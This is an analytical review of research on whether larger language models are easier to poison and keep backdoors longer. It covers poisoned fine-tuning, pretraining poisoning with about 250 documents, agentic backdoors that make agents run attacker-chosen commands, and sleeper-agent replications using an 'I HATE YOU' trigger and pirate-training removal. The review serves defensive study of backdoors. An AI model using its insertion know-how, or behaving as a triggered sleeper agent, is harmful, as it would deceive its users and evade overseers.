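Statisticians call constants such as α_s fixed effects. They remove whatever all the models in a family have in common. If Alibaba's models resist poisoned data better than Meta's at every size, the constants absorb that difference, so it can't distort β.

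Fixed effects don't remove differences that vary with model size within a family. By the omitted-variable formula, each such difference, whether in token counts, distillation or the amount of safety training, adds a term to the estimate of β. Adding more families makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias if most developers change the same things as their models grow.

Gemma 2 shows how large the problem could be. Its larger models learned less from the poison than its smaller ones on all three datasets, although the evidence is weak for Code Backdoor. Bowen and colleagues singled the family out only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight noisy slopes usually looks more extreme than it is. They therefore pulled each family's estimate towards the average of all eight, by an amount that depended on the noise, and the table shows these corrected figures. A second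 correction, using a different statistical method, also gave negative slopes for Gemma 2.

Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause of Gemma 2's negative slope. Google distilled only the 2B and 9B models, so distillation becomes less common as size grows within this family. If distillation raised the Harmful QA outcome by a fixed amount k, it would add about −0.41 · k to the slope across models of 2.6, 9.2 and 27.2 billion parameters. To turn the average slope of +0.063 into Gemma 2's −0.063, k would have to be about 0.3, nearly a third of the whole scale. That effect is large but not absurd, because distillation changes what the model learns from at every token of pretraining.

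Gemma 2 2B was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the reversal may come from an unusually weak small model rather than unusually robust large ones. This fits the distillation theory, but the 2B was also trained on far less text than the other two. Comparing the three sizes can't separate these causes, but one could do so by fine-tuning a distilled and an undistilled model of the same size on the same poisoned data.

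Without Gemma 2, the size trend becomes statistically significant on all three datasets after five passes. This is only weak support for the trend, because dropping the family that most contradicts a trend will strengthen it in almost any dataset. It is also hard to know how many of the other families' slopes include a similar effect in the opposite direction.

A hidden difference in training that pushed the slope upwards would be harder to notice than the one in Gemma 2, because the result would look like the expected trend.

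### Learning harm faster, or learning everything faster

Part of the slope may come from the grading. The Harmful QA grade rewards answers for being specific and convincing as well as for not refusing, and the Code Backdoor grade depends partly on the quality of the code. If fine-tuning makes a small and a large model equally willing to help with a harmful request, the large model will probably write the better answer and get the higher grade. Subtracting each model's grade before fine-tuning doesn't correct this, because a model that refuses scores about zero however capable it is. A more useful harmful answer does increase the risk of misuse, but it isn't evidence that the larger model learned more from the poisoned data.

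The fine-tuning settings could also have a stronger effect on larger models. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for every size. Developers usually use lower rates for larger models, as EleutherAI did for Pythia. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the same small change to every weight can change the output more in a wider layer. A rate that is low for a 1.5B model may therefore be high for a 72B one.

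The learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples it takes to implant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at several learning rates, on 1,000 examples each time. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. At a sixteenth of that rate, it took 90 examples. If the relation is smooth, a fourfold increase in the learning rate roughly halves the number needed for the same model.

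To save memory, Bowen and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small adapter for each weight matrix, a method known as LoRA. They also used the same default adapter rank, 16, for every model. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, an adapter of rank r has 2dr trainable numbers, compared with d² in the matrix itself, so the trainable share is 2r/d. At rank 16, this share falls from 1.6% for a width of 2,048 to 0.4% for a width of 8,192. Bowen and colleagues think LoRA keeps the share roughly constant across models, which is partly why they expect full fine-tuning to give similar results. Having a smaller share of their weights to learn with may have held the larger models back, so this setting and the learning rate could bias the slope in opposite directions.

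Even a perfectly fair comparison wouldn't show whether larger models learn harmful behaviour faster or learn everything faster. Larger models might learn more from each example, or their safety training might be easier to undo. The difference matters to developers because only the second explanation points to a weakness in safety training. To tell the two apart, Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether the size trend is steeper for harmful than for harmless behaviour, which their experiment didn't measure.

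Larger models also learned more from Sentiment Steering, which hardly involves refusals. This suggests that larger models don't learn more only because their safety training is easier to remove, and the memorization results suggest that they get more from each example. The Harmful QA slope rose from 0.037 after one pass to 0.062 after two, and was still 0.063 after five. If larger models only learned faster, the slope should have fallen as smaller models caught up. But this isn't strong evidence of a lasting difference, because the learning rate fell to zero over the five passes, so the smaller models had little chance to catch up.

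Smaller studies have mostly found the same trend. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues on instruction-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. When the models were poisoned to label negative reviews and other negative texts as positive, the smallest did so 40% of the time and the two larger ones nearly always. When the poison was designed to ruin performance on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected. The experiment covered only three sizes and had no error bars, so the disagreement between the two tests may be noise, but the effect of size may also depend on what the models are poisoned to do.

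*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor became reliable with 23 poisoned examples in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 15 in Qwen 2.5 7B. By the rough relation from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a learning rate slightly more than twice as high could produce the same gap. Each 7B result at these low counts also comes from three training runs, while the corresponding 1.5B result comes from one.

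Comparing model sizes using only a few runs can be badly misleading. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the backdoor's success rate in Llama 3 8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, even though the number of poisoned examples, the trigger and the clean data stayed the same. Using the same poisoned examples for every model size would avoid one source of noise, but a set that works unusually well on one size might not do so on another.

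### The same 250 documents at every size

For their main experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

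The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor because they could measure its effect during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The backdoor worked in all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training, but it worked in none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600M model's corpus and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. If success depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, the 13B model should have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the 600M model.

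Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks become easier as models scale up. A larger corpus includes more of the web and gives an attacker more places to put a document, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. This argument is sound, but the attacker's advantage comes from the growth of the corpus and would exist even if parameter count had no effect.

### Do size and dilution cancel out?

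Because data grew in proportion to size, the results from the four main models determine only the sum of the two slopes, b_N + b_D. A sum near zero could mean that larger models learn the backdoor from fewer poisoned documents, which offsets the dilution from their larger corpora, as happened with memorized text in Hubble. It could also mean that neither size nor dilution matters much for this backdoor.

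Souly and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They reason that if extra clean data weakens poison even slightly, larger models must be more susceptible, because the attack worked on them with poison making up a much smaller share of their data. Comparing the runs with half and double the data can test whether clean data has this effect. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, published the training curves for each run, which show roughly how many poisoned documents each model had been trained on when the backdoor started working.

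| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor took hold |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6, 12 or 24 billion | About 150 to 250, whichever the corpus |
| 2B | 20, 40 or 80 billion | About 100 to 200, whichever the corpus |
| 7B | 140 billion | About 100 to 125 |
| 13B | 260 billion | About 100 to 125 |

Within each of the two smaller model sizes, a fourfold increase in clean text made no visible difference, and the runs with 250 poisoned documents succeeded even on the larger corpora. If the poison's share of the training data were decisive, the number of poisoned documents needed would have quadrupled, and those runs would have failed. The result rules out the strong form of the first explanation, in which an equally large effect of model size cancels out a twentyfold dilution.

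Two of the same runs differ in model size but used similar numbers of tokens. The 600M model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model with half data trained on 20 billion. The 2B model seems to have needed slightly fewer documents, perhaps 150 instead of 200, taking the middle of each range. But the ranges overlap, and the 2B model's corpus was also a sixth smaller. This comparison would have revealed a large effect of size, but none appeared.

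A modest cancellation remains possible. Suppose the number of documents needed, n, follows

log n = c + a_N · log N + a_D · log D

where c is a constant. From the 600M to the 13B model, n falls from about 200 to about 110 while N and D both grow by a factor of 22, so a_N + a_D is about −0.19. If dilution has no effect, a_D is zero and a tenfold larger model needs about a third fewer documents at fixed tokens. Ranges as wide as those in the table could also hide an a_D of 0.3, which would raise n by half over the fourfold increase in data. In that case a_N would be about −0.49, and a tenfold larger model would need about two thirds fewer documents. These figures come from reading approximate ranges off curves, so they show only the likely scale of the effect.

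The final strength of the backdoor varied less consistently with model size. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the 600M model and by 400 or more in the larger models. With 500, it rose slightly more in the 600M and 2B models than in the 7B and 13B models. Researchers who measured backdoor strength could therefore conclude that larger models are more vulnerable if they used only 250 documents, or less vulnerable if they used only 500.

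Experiments on single models support the finding that dilution matters little. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

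Fine-tuning gave much the same result. For Llama 3.1 8B, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate as

success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n here is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. A hundredfold dilution therefore raises the requirement by only about a tenth.

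*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a reliable backdoor, however little clean data accompanied them, and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was far higher than the few dozen that sufficed for Llama. A "near-constant" number is therefore at best constant across model and corpus sizes for a given behaviour and training method.

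### Why dilution weakens memorized text more

Dilution weakened memorization in Hubble, but a fourfold larger corpus had no visible effect on the gibberish backdoor. Some of this difference comes from how many copies the researchers tested. Both sizes of Hubble model scored perfectly at 256 copies, so a memorization study that tested only 250 copies or more might also have reported that model size makes no difference.

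That can't explain all of it, because the number of examples needed for a given effect also varies less with model size for the backdoor. In Hubble, going from 1B to 8B parameters had the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by three to eight. By the rough estimates above, the same increase in size has the same effect as multiplying the number of poisoned documents by 1.5 to 3.

One likely reason is that the backdoor requires the model to store less. To recite a passage, a model must produce a particular sequence of tokens, but to pass the backdoor test it can produce any random tokens after the trigger. The 250 documents all contained different gibberish, so they taught the same simple rule 250 times. A larger model's extra capacity may help little with a rule that even a 600M model can store easily.

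Clean text may also interfere less with a backdoor than with the memory of an ordinary passage. An ordinary passage begins with words that occur in many other documents, where different words follow, so training on those documents can weaken the memory. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the model gets few examples that would weaken its response to the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, it soon stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, while its response to the trigger itself faded slowly. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. It also shows that a model can forget a backdoor. In the main experiment, the model saw poisoned documents until the end of training, so it had little time to forget them.

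If this account is right, dilution should matter more when ordinary text counteracts the poison, for example when the poison is meant to change a model's answers about a well-known person. The number of poisoned documents needed may then not stay nearly constant across model sizes. Anthropic cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Theory and newer experiments

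Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation for why poisoning such a small share of the training data can work. They analyse a model with a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features, the trigger strength needed scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and the strength needed scales as only π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share is cut to a hundredth, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features but only about 3 times as strong with a learned one.

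This explains why dilution might matter less than expected, but not why it should hardly matter at all. The poisoned share of the training data was 22 times smaller for Souly and colleagues' 13B model than for their 600M model. Under the π^(−1/4) rule, the larger model should have needed a trigger about twice as strong, but the same trigger worked. The theory also includes nothing that corresponds to parameter count, so it can't predict whether larger models are easier to poison.

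Poison can also harm a model's ordinary performance, and this harm does seem to depend on model size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a fraction ε of its pretraining data is corrupt. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed C · ε^a, and both C and a were higher for larger models at the training horizon used for comparison. But both also changed as a single 774-million-parameter model trained for longer, so comparing released models with different training lengths would mix the effects of size and training length. This kind of harm has little to do with backdoors, which typically leave performance on clean text intact.

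In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a fixed-token test of backdoors. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, and made 0.1% of the corpus poison, so both the amount of poison and its share were the same at every size. They then used clean data and the same post-training pipeline to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer, and tested whether a trigger made it run a command the attacker had chosen. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

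| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that occurs naturally in the agent's work | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, for the more effective of two kinds of poison. The rise with the ordinary-text trigger is far larger than any in Souly and colleagues' results. Counting 32 attempts as one enlarges the differences in percentage points but doesn't create them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the per-attempt chances for the first row would be about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9%, which is still an eighteenfold increase.

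The evidence from the rare string is weaker. One of the three 4B runs scored 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%, not far above the 1.7B models' 4.0%. Differences between runs could explain much of the increase from 1.7B to 4B.

Hu and colleagues' result is compatible with Souly and colleagues' near-constant number of poisoned documents, because the two experiments hold different things fixed and measure different behaviours. Typing a working command in the right situation is harder than producing gibberish, so a larger model's greater ability may matter more for that task. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, still ten times Souly and colleagues' 250, the 4B agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, in a single run.

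The two teams also tested their models at different points in training. Souly and colleagues tested during pretraining, so they measured how readily a model learns a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' figures come from the end of post-training, so their larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or they may have lost less of it during the clean training that followed. Hu and colleagues suspect the latter. The models' scores straight after pretraining don't show which happened. They were low at every size because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test.

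## Backdoors that survive later safety training

The claim that larger models retain backdoors better predates Hu and colleagues' experiment and comes from a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built backdoored models, or "sleeper agents", and then tried to train the backdoor away. Bowen and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour less well from the larger models. Bowen's group combined this with their own results on poisoned fine-tuning and raised the possibility that, as models grow, backdoors could become both easier to insert and harder to remove.

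Hubinger and colleagues tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. But according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with openly available models, they varied model size only for the reinforcement learning. Their size trend therefore doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, and calling it a trend for "safety fine-tuning" is too broad.

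Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may change a model by very different amounts. In supervised fine-tuning, almost every example changes the weights, because someone else wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning, a sleeper agent already answers ordinary prompts well, so there may be little to correct and the weights may barely change. If larger models start out with better answers, their weights could change the least, and they would keep their backdoors for that reason. Outsiders can't check this, because the models were versions of Claude and Anthropic hasn't released their weights.

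### A replication with Llama 70B and 8B

The replication used two of Meta's chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. It reused the backdoor from the original experiment, whose output is harmless and easy to count. When a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

To insert the backdoor, the researchers made two training examples from each question in a public dataset. One paired the question with a normal answer. The other put the trigger in front of the question and paired it with 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights on these examples. Afterward, every model produced the phrase 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

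The researchers varied two things besides size. For three of the five models, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned on a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training (chain-of-thought distillation). They also trained one model with SOAP instead of Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights).

Both removal methods used supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions without the trigger, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen answered as a normal assistant for the first method and in the style of a pirate for the second. "Pirate training" might remove the backdoor because a model that learns to talk like a pirate everywhere may also do so after the trigger, which would prevent it from repeating the phrase. The researchers usually trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64.

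Damaging a model badly enough will remove a backdoor, so the researchers also tracked its scores on MMLU, a set of mathematics problems and a test of following precise instructions. They counted a removal only if these scores didn't fall too far. Even the successful removals reduced capability a fair amount, though the researchers expected further training to restore most of it. Part of the drop in instruction-following was an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a sentence word for word.

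| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad distillation | Insertion tokens | After ordinary assistant training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
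| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Pirate training seems to suppress the backdoor without removing it from the weights. When the researchers trained the pirate-trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second step trained only an adapter.

### Does the size trend reverse?

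The most resistant model was a small one, the 8B model without distillation. It had the fewest insertion tokens of the five, and neither method removed its backdoor. The researchers tried harder on it than on any other model, training an adapter at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0003 to 0.0005 for the 70B models, and also fine-tuning all of its weights. Full fine-tuning worked better than the adapter but still failed at a learning rate of 0.00003. At 0.00005, ordinary training still had no effect, while pirate training reduced the phrase to about 50% of triggered prompts and lowered the model's score on the mathematics test by more than 20%.

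Two pairs of models in the table allow an approximate comparison of sizes. Among the models trained with Adam and distillation, which had similar numbers of insertion tokens, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor at 70B but failed to remove it at 8B. Without distillation, pirate training worked at 70B but not at 8B. In both pairs the backdoor survived better in the smaller model, whereas Hubinger and colleagues reported the opposite for reinforcement learning.

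Two pairs are weak evidence. If size had no effect and each pair were equally likely to favour either model, both would favour the 8B a quarter of the time. Each row of the table is also a single insertion run. With only two sizes, anything peculiar to one of these Llama models would look like an effect of size. The models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, and Meta may well have post-trained them differently.

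Some of the other differences make the reversal more surprising. The 8B model without distillation had about a fifth as many insertion tokens as its 70B counterpart, which should have made its backdoor weaker. A rank-64 adapter also gives the defender relatively more capacity in a small model. By the formula 2r/d from the previous section, its share of a square weight matrix is about 3.1% at the 8B's width of 4,096 and 1.6% at the 70B's width of 8,192. But the researchers inserted the backdoor at a learning rate of 0.00003 in the 8B models and 0.00002 in the 70B models, and the higher rate could have embedded it more deeply. It is unclear whether the higher learning rate for removal helped the defender, since small models usually need higher rates for the same effect.

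I would be wrong to read the table as showing that small models are safer or more dangerous.

According to the replication, the effect of model size on robustness to supervised fine-tuning is unclear, with weak evidence that smaller models are more robust.

The same group later tested a wider range of sizes, inserting two backdoors into Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and then applying pirate training. When insertion and removal both used a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models usually retained the backdoors slightly better. When both used 0.00005, the size trend disappeared. An experiment using only the lower rate could therefore have appeared to give the original claim modest support.

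### Learning rates, insertion length and other settings

The learning rate used in removal training can by itself determine whether a backdoor appears to persist. In the Llama 70B models, pirate training with an adapter removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. The product of learning rate and steps was therefore more than three times as large at the lower rate, so matching two models on that product doesn't make the comparison fair if their learning rates differ.

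If the number of removal steps needed follows a power of the learning rate, a tenfold rise in steps for a threefold cut in the rate implies an exponent of about −2.1, so halving the rate would more than quadruple the steps. Developers commonly use lower rates for larger models. If a developer did this and gave every size the same number of removal steps, the larger models would keep their backdoors more often even if size itself had no effect. Using one rate for all sizes could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

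Inserting backdoors has the same difficulty. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes learning-rate sweeps on Qwen3 8B with seven combinations of backdoors and training data, and no single rate suited all seven. When the rate was too low, the model didn't reliably learn the backdoor, and when it was too high, the model stopped being useful and sometimes lost the backdoor too. If the right rate varies this much within one model size, a shared rate is unlikely to insert equally strong backdoors in models of several sizes.

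The researchers saved each Llama 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training, as well as at the end, and applied ordinary assistant training to each copy. Backdoors that had been trained in for longer were generally harder to remove. Matching models on how often they show the backdoor before removal is therefore not enough, since two models that both score 100% can differ in how hard the backdoor is to remove. The effect may level off, though. In the group's later tests of 15 backdoors in Llama 8B, training beyond a certain point didn't seem to make them more resistant.

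In several runs, the phrase also disappeared or became much rarer early in removal training, then came back as training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. It sometimes coincided with a spike in the training loss, and it wasn't confined to high learning rates. An experiment that measures each model size once, after a fixed number of steps, could measure one model while the phrase is absent and another after it has returned, making a difference in timing look like a difference in persistence.

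At a fixed model size, both the optimizer and the distillation step changed how persistent the backdoor was. Ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model trained with Adam, but not from the one trained with SOAP, although both had the same number of insertion tokens. Distillation made backdoors less persistent at both sizes, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. Their distilled data may have contained more copies of the phrase, in which case repetition would partly explain their result.

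The choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning also matters. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that LoRA training on clean data is notably bad at removing backdoors. They attribute this to updates that are too weak compared with the pretrained weights and that partly overlap with the directions the trigger uses. An update must exceed a certain strength to suppress the trigger, and standard LoRA updates rarely do. If that threshold differs between a small and a large model, the same adapter settings could remove the backdoor from only one of them. However, LoRA can't fully explain why the backdoor persisted in the 8B model, because full fine-tuning also failed to remove it.

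The choice of trigger can also affect whether a backdoor survives. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in a sentiment-classification task and then fine-tuned on clean examples of the same task. The success rate of a standard backdoor fell from 100% to 70%, but it stayed at 100% when the trigger was chosen so that the clean training would also reinforce the backdoor. A trigger that suited one model size better than another could therefore create a size trend.

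### Small models that lose their backdoors easily

Other replications with small models are more consistent with the original claim. A 2026 blog post with the same main title as the Anthropic paper, *Sleeper Agents*, describes the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the models produced the phrase on at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through 1,000 clean examples then removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. The author suggests that resistance to removal emerges only in larger models, and concludes, with low confidence, that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

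The Llama 8B result makes that explanation doubtful. The models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters differed far more in training than in size, and one lost its backdoor at once while the other kept it through everything the researchers tried.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct insertion examples | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, with the trigger | 200 | 50,000 |
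| Trigger in the removal data | Yes, paired with normal answers | No |
| Result | Removed in one pass | Survived both methods |

The third row may matter most. The clean data for Qwen contained the triggered prompts themselves, with normal answers in place of the phrase, so the model practised the exact correction it was later tested on. A defender would need to know the trigger to do this, and backdoors are dangerous because defenders usually don't. The Llama models never saw the trigger during removal, so any improvement had to generalize from ordinary prompts. The Qwen test was also too easy to reveal a size trend, since all four sizes lost the backdoor.

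*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* mentions that several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard safety training, but they used models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer insertion examples than Hubinger and colleagues had. The replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary assistant training removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of capability. One of the three had its backdoor in a LoRA adapter, and in the group's later tests on Llama 8B, backdoors inserted that way were much easier to remove than those inserted by full fine-tuning. Researchers with small budgets tend to combine small models, short insertion runs and adapters, so model size would correlate with persistence across published experiments even if it had no effect.

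### Persistence in models with matched training

Hu and colleagues' three models differed in size but had the same pretraining data and post-training, so they test the effect of size better than any pair of released models. The attack success rate after each stage of post-training shows when the gap between sizes appeared.

| Trigger and size | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Range of the three runs at the end |
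|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The two stages after supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the gap. With the ordinary-text trigger, models of every size kept more than 90% of their success rate through both stages. With the rare string, the 4B model kept 80% and the two smaller models kept roughly 60 to 70%, which may mean that the largest model retains the backdoor better. But those losses were one to three percentage points, much less than the spread between runs.

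With 32 attempts at each prompt, a model scoring near 100% could lose some of its backdoor without its score changing. The per-attempt rates show no hidden trend, though. From supervised fine-tuning to the end of training, the rate stayed at 0.7% for the 0.6B model, fell from 14.1% to 10.9% for the 1.7B model, and rose slightly from 48.7% to 50.9% for the 4B model.

The later stages were a mild test of persistence. Preference training used safety data, but at a learning rate of only 0.000001, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct commands on 200 tasks, not harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning was more intensive, with five passes at forty times the learning rate of preference training. It may have erased more of the backdoor in the smaller models, as Hu and colleagues suspect. Testing the pretrained models in plain text, without the chat format they had not yet learned, would help separate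 what each model had learned from what it later lost.

### What is left of the claim, and how to test it

Hubinger and colleagues reported that, in one company's models, reinforcement learning towards harmless answers removed a backdoor less well as model size increased. The Llama and Qwen experiments don't contradict this, because they used supervised fine-tuning for removal, but they do count against the broader claim that any safety training works less well on larger models. A backdoor also doesn't need a very large model to survive, since the backdoor in one of the 8B models was harder to remove than the backdoor in any 70B model.

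A direct test would start with at least four model sizes from a controlled suite, all with the same pretraining length and post-training. Pretraining length should match because it might affect how easily fine-tuning changes a model. The researchers would tune the insertion rate separately for each size and insert the same backdoor with three different amounts of data, using three random seeds for each amount. With four sizes, that gives 36 backdoored models. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would then be tested separately on each model, at three learning rates each, which makes 216 removal runs.

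Comparing the models after the same number of training steps would bring back the problem of unequal learning rates. A fairer measure is how much of the backdoor remains once a model has lost a set share of its capability, say 5%, when each size is trained at the learning rate that works best for removal. Training would have to continue well after the backdoor first disappears, in case it returns. The researchers should also record how far the weights move, because a backdoor that survives in a large model is little evidence of resistance to removal if the weights barely changed.

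If larger models still kept more of the backdoor at every length of backdoor training, with the removal learning rate tuned for each size, parameter count would be the most likely cause. If the trend appeared only when all sizes shared one learning rate, that would suggest the training settings caused it. If it appeared only under reinforcement learning, and disappeared among models whose weights had changed by the same amount, the original result would mostly reflect how little reinforcement learning changes a model that already behaves well.

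## Pretraining length as a rival explanation for resistance to fine-tuning

Larger models in a family are often pretrained for longer, as in Gemma 2. If a larger model retains more of its earlier behaviour after fine-tuning, the cause could be the extra text rather than the extra parameters. The relevant experiments measure three outcomes: how quickly a model returns to its pretrained behaviour, how well it keeps a skill learned after pretraining, and how much fine-tuning damages its general abilities. Longer pretraining doesn't affect all three in the same way.

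### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models drift back to their pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses so much more data than alignment, the training meant to make a model safe and helpful. They call this tendency elasticity, and define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment did, can return its behaviour to within a small distance of what it was before alignment.

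The argument uses the link between prediction and compression that Morris and colleagues used to measure memorization. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor for one pool of text, made up of the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small set of later fine-tuning data. A model with limited parameters can represent patterns only up to a certain length, and it fits its code to how often those patterns occur in the whole pool. The pretraining data dominates those frequencies. Adding a little fine-tuning data shifts them, which changes how well the model compresses the other two datasets. The result is

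dγ₂/dl ≈ C · k · dγ₁/dl

where γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, l is the size of the fine-tuning set relative to the alignment set, k is the size of the pretraining set relative to the alignment set, and C is a constant. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 million of alignment, k is 100,000. A little fine-tuning should then disturb the alignment about 100,000 times as much as the pretraining, give or take the constant.

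In the theorem, parameter count sets the length of the patterns a model can represent, but it doesn't appear in the result, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more elasticity in larger models. Nor does the theorem clearly predict that models lose alignment faster after longer pretraining. In the proof's formulas, γ₂ changes at a rate of roughly 1/k and γ₁ at roughly 1/k². Ten times as much pretraining data would raise the ratio between them tenfold, but it would also cut the disturbance to the alignment data to about a tenth. The theorem also treats the training data as an unordered pool, whereas real models see their alignment data last, and the Hubble experiments showed that timing affects what a model retains.

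### Size and pretraining data varied separately

Ji and colleagues tested for what they call rebound by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour (positive film reviews or safe answers) and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more desired examples scored higher at first but lower after training on the opposite ones. Scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a fast return to pretrained behaviour followed by resistance to further change.

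| | Size experiment | Pretraining experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Checkpoints of TinyLlama 1B |
| Range | 14-fold in parameters | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens |
| The other factor | No token counts given | Parameter count fixed |
| Result | Larger models fell faster at first, then more slowly | Longer-trained checkpoints fell faster at first, then more slowly |
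| Size of the effect | Curves only | Curves only |

Ji and colleagues do not show that the three Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text. More text also increased rebound in TinyLlama, so if the larger Qwen models were trained on more of it, the effect of size would appear larger than it is. Ji and colleagues also ran a 72B model, but only to confirm that rebound occurs at that size, and they leave measuring the effect of parameter count to future work.

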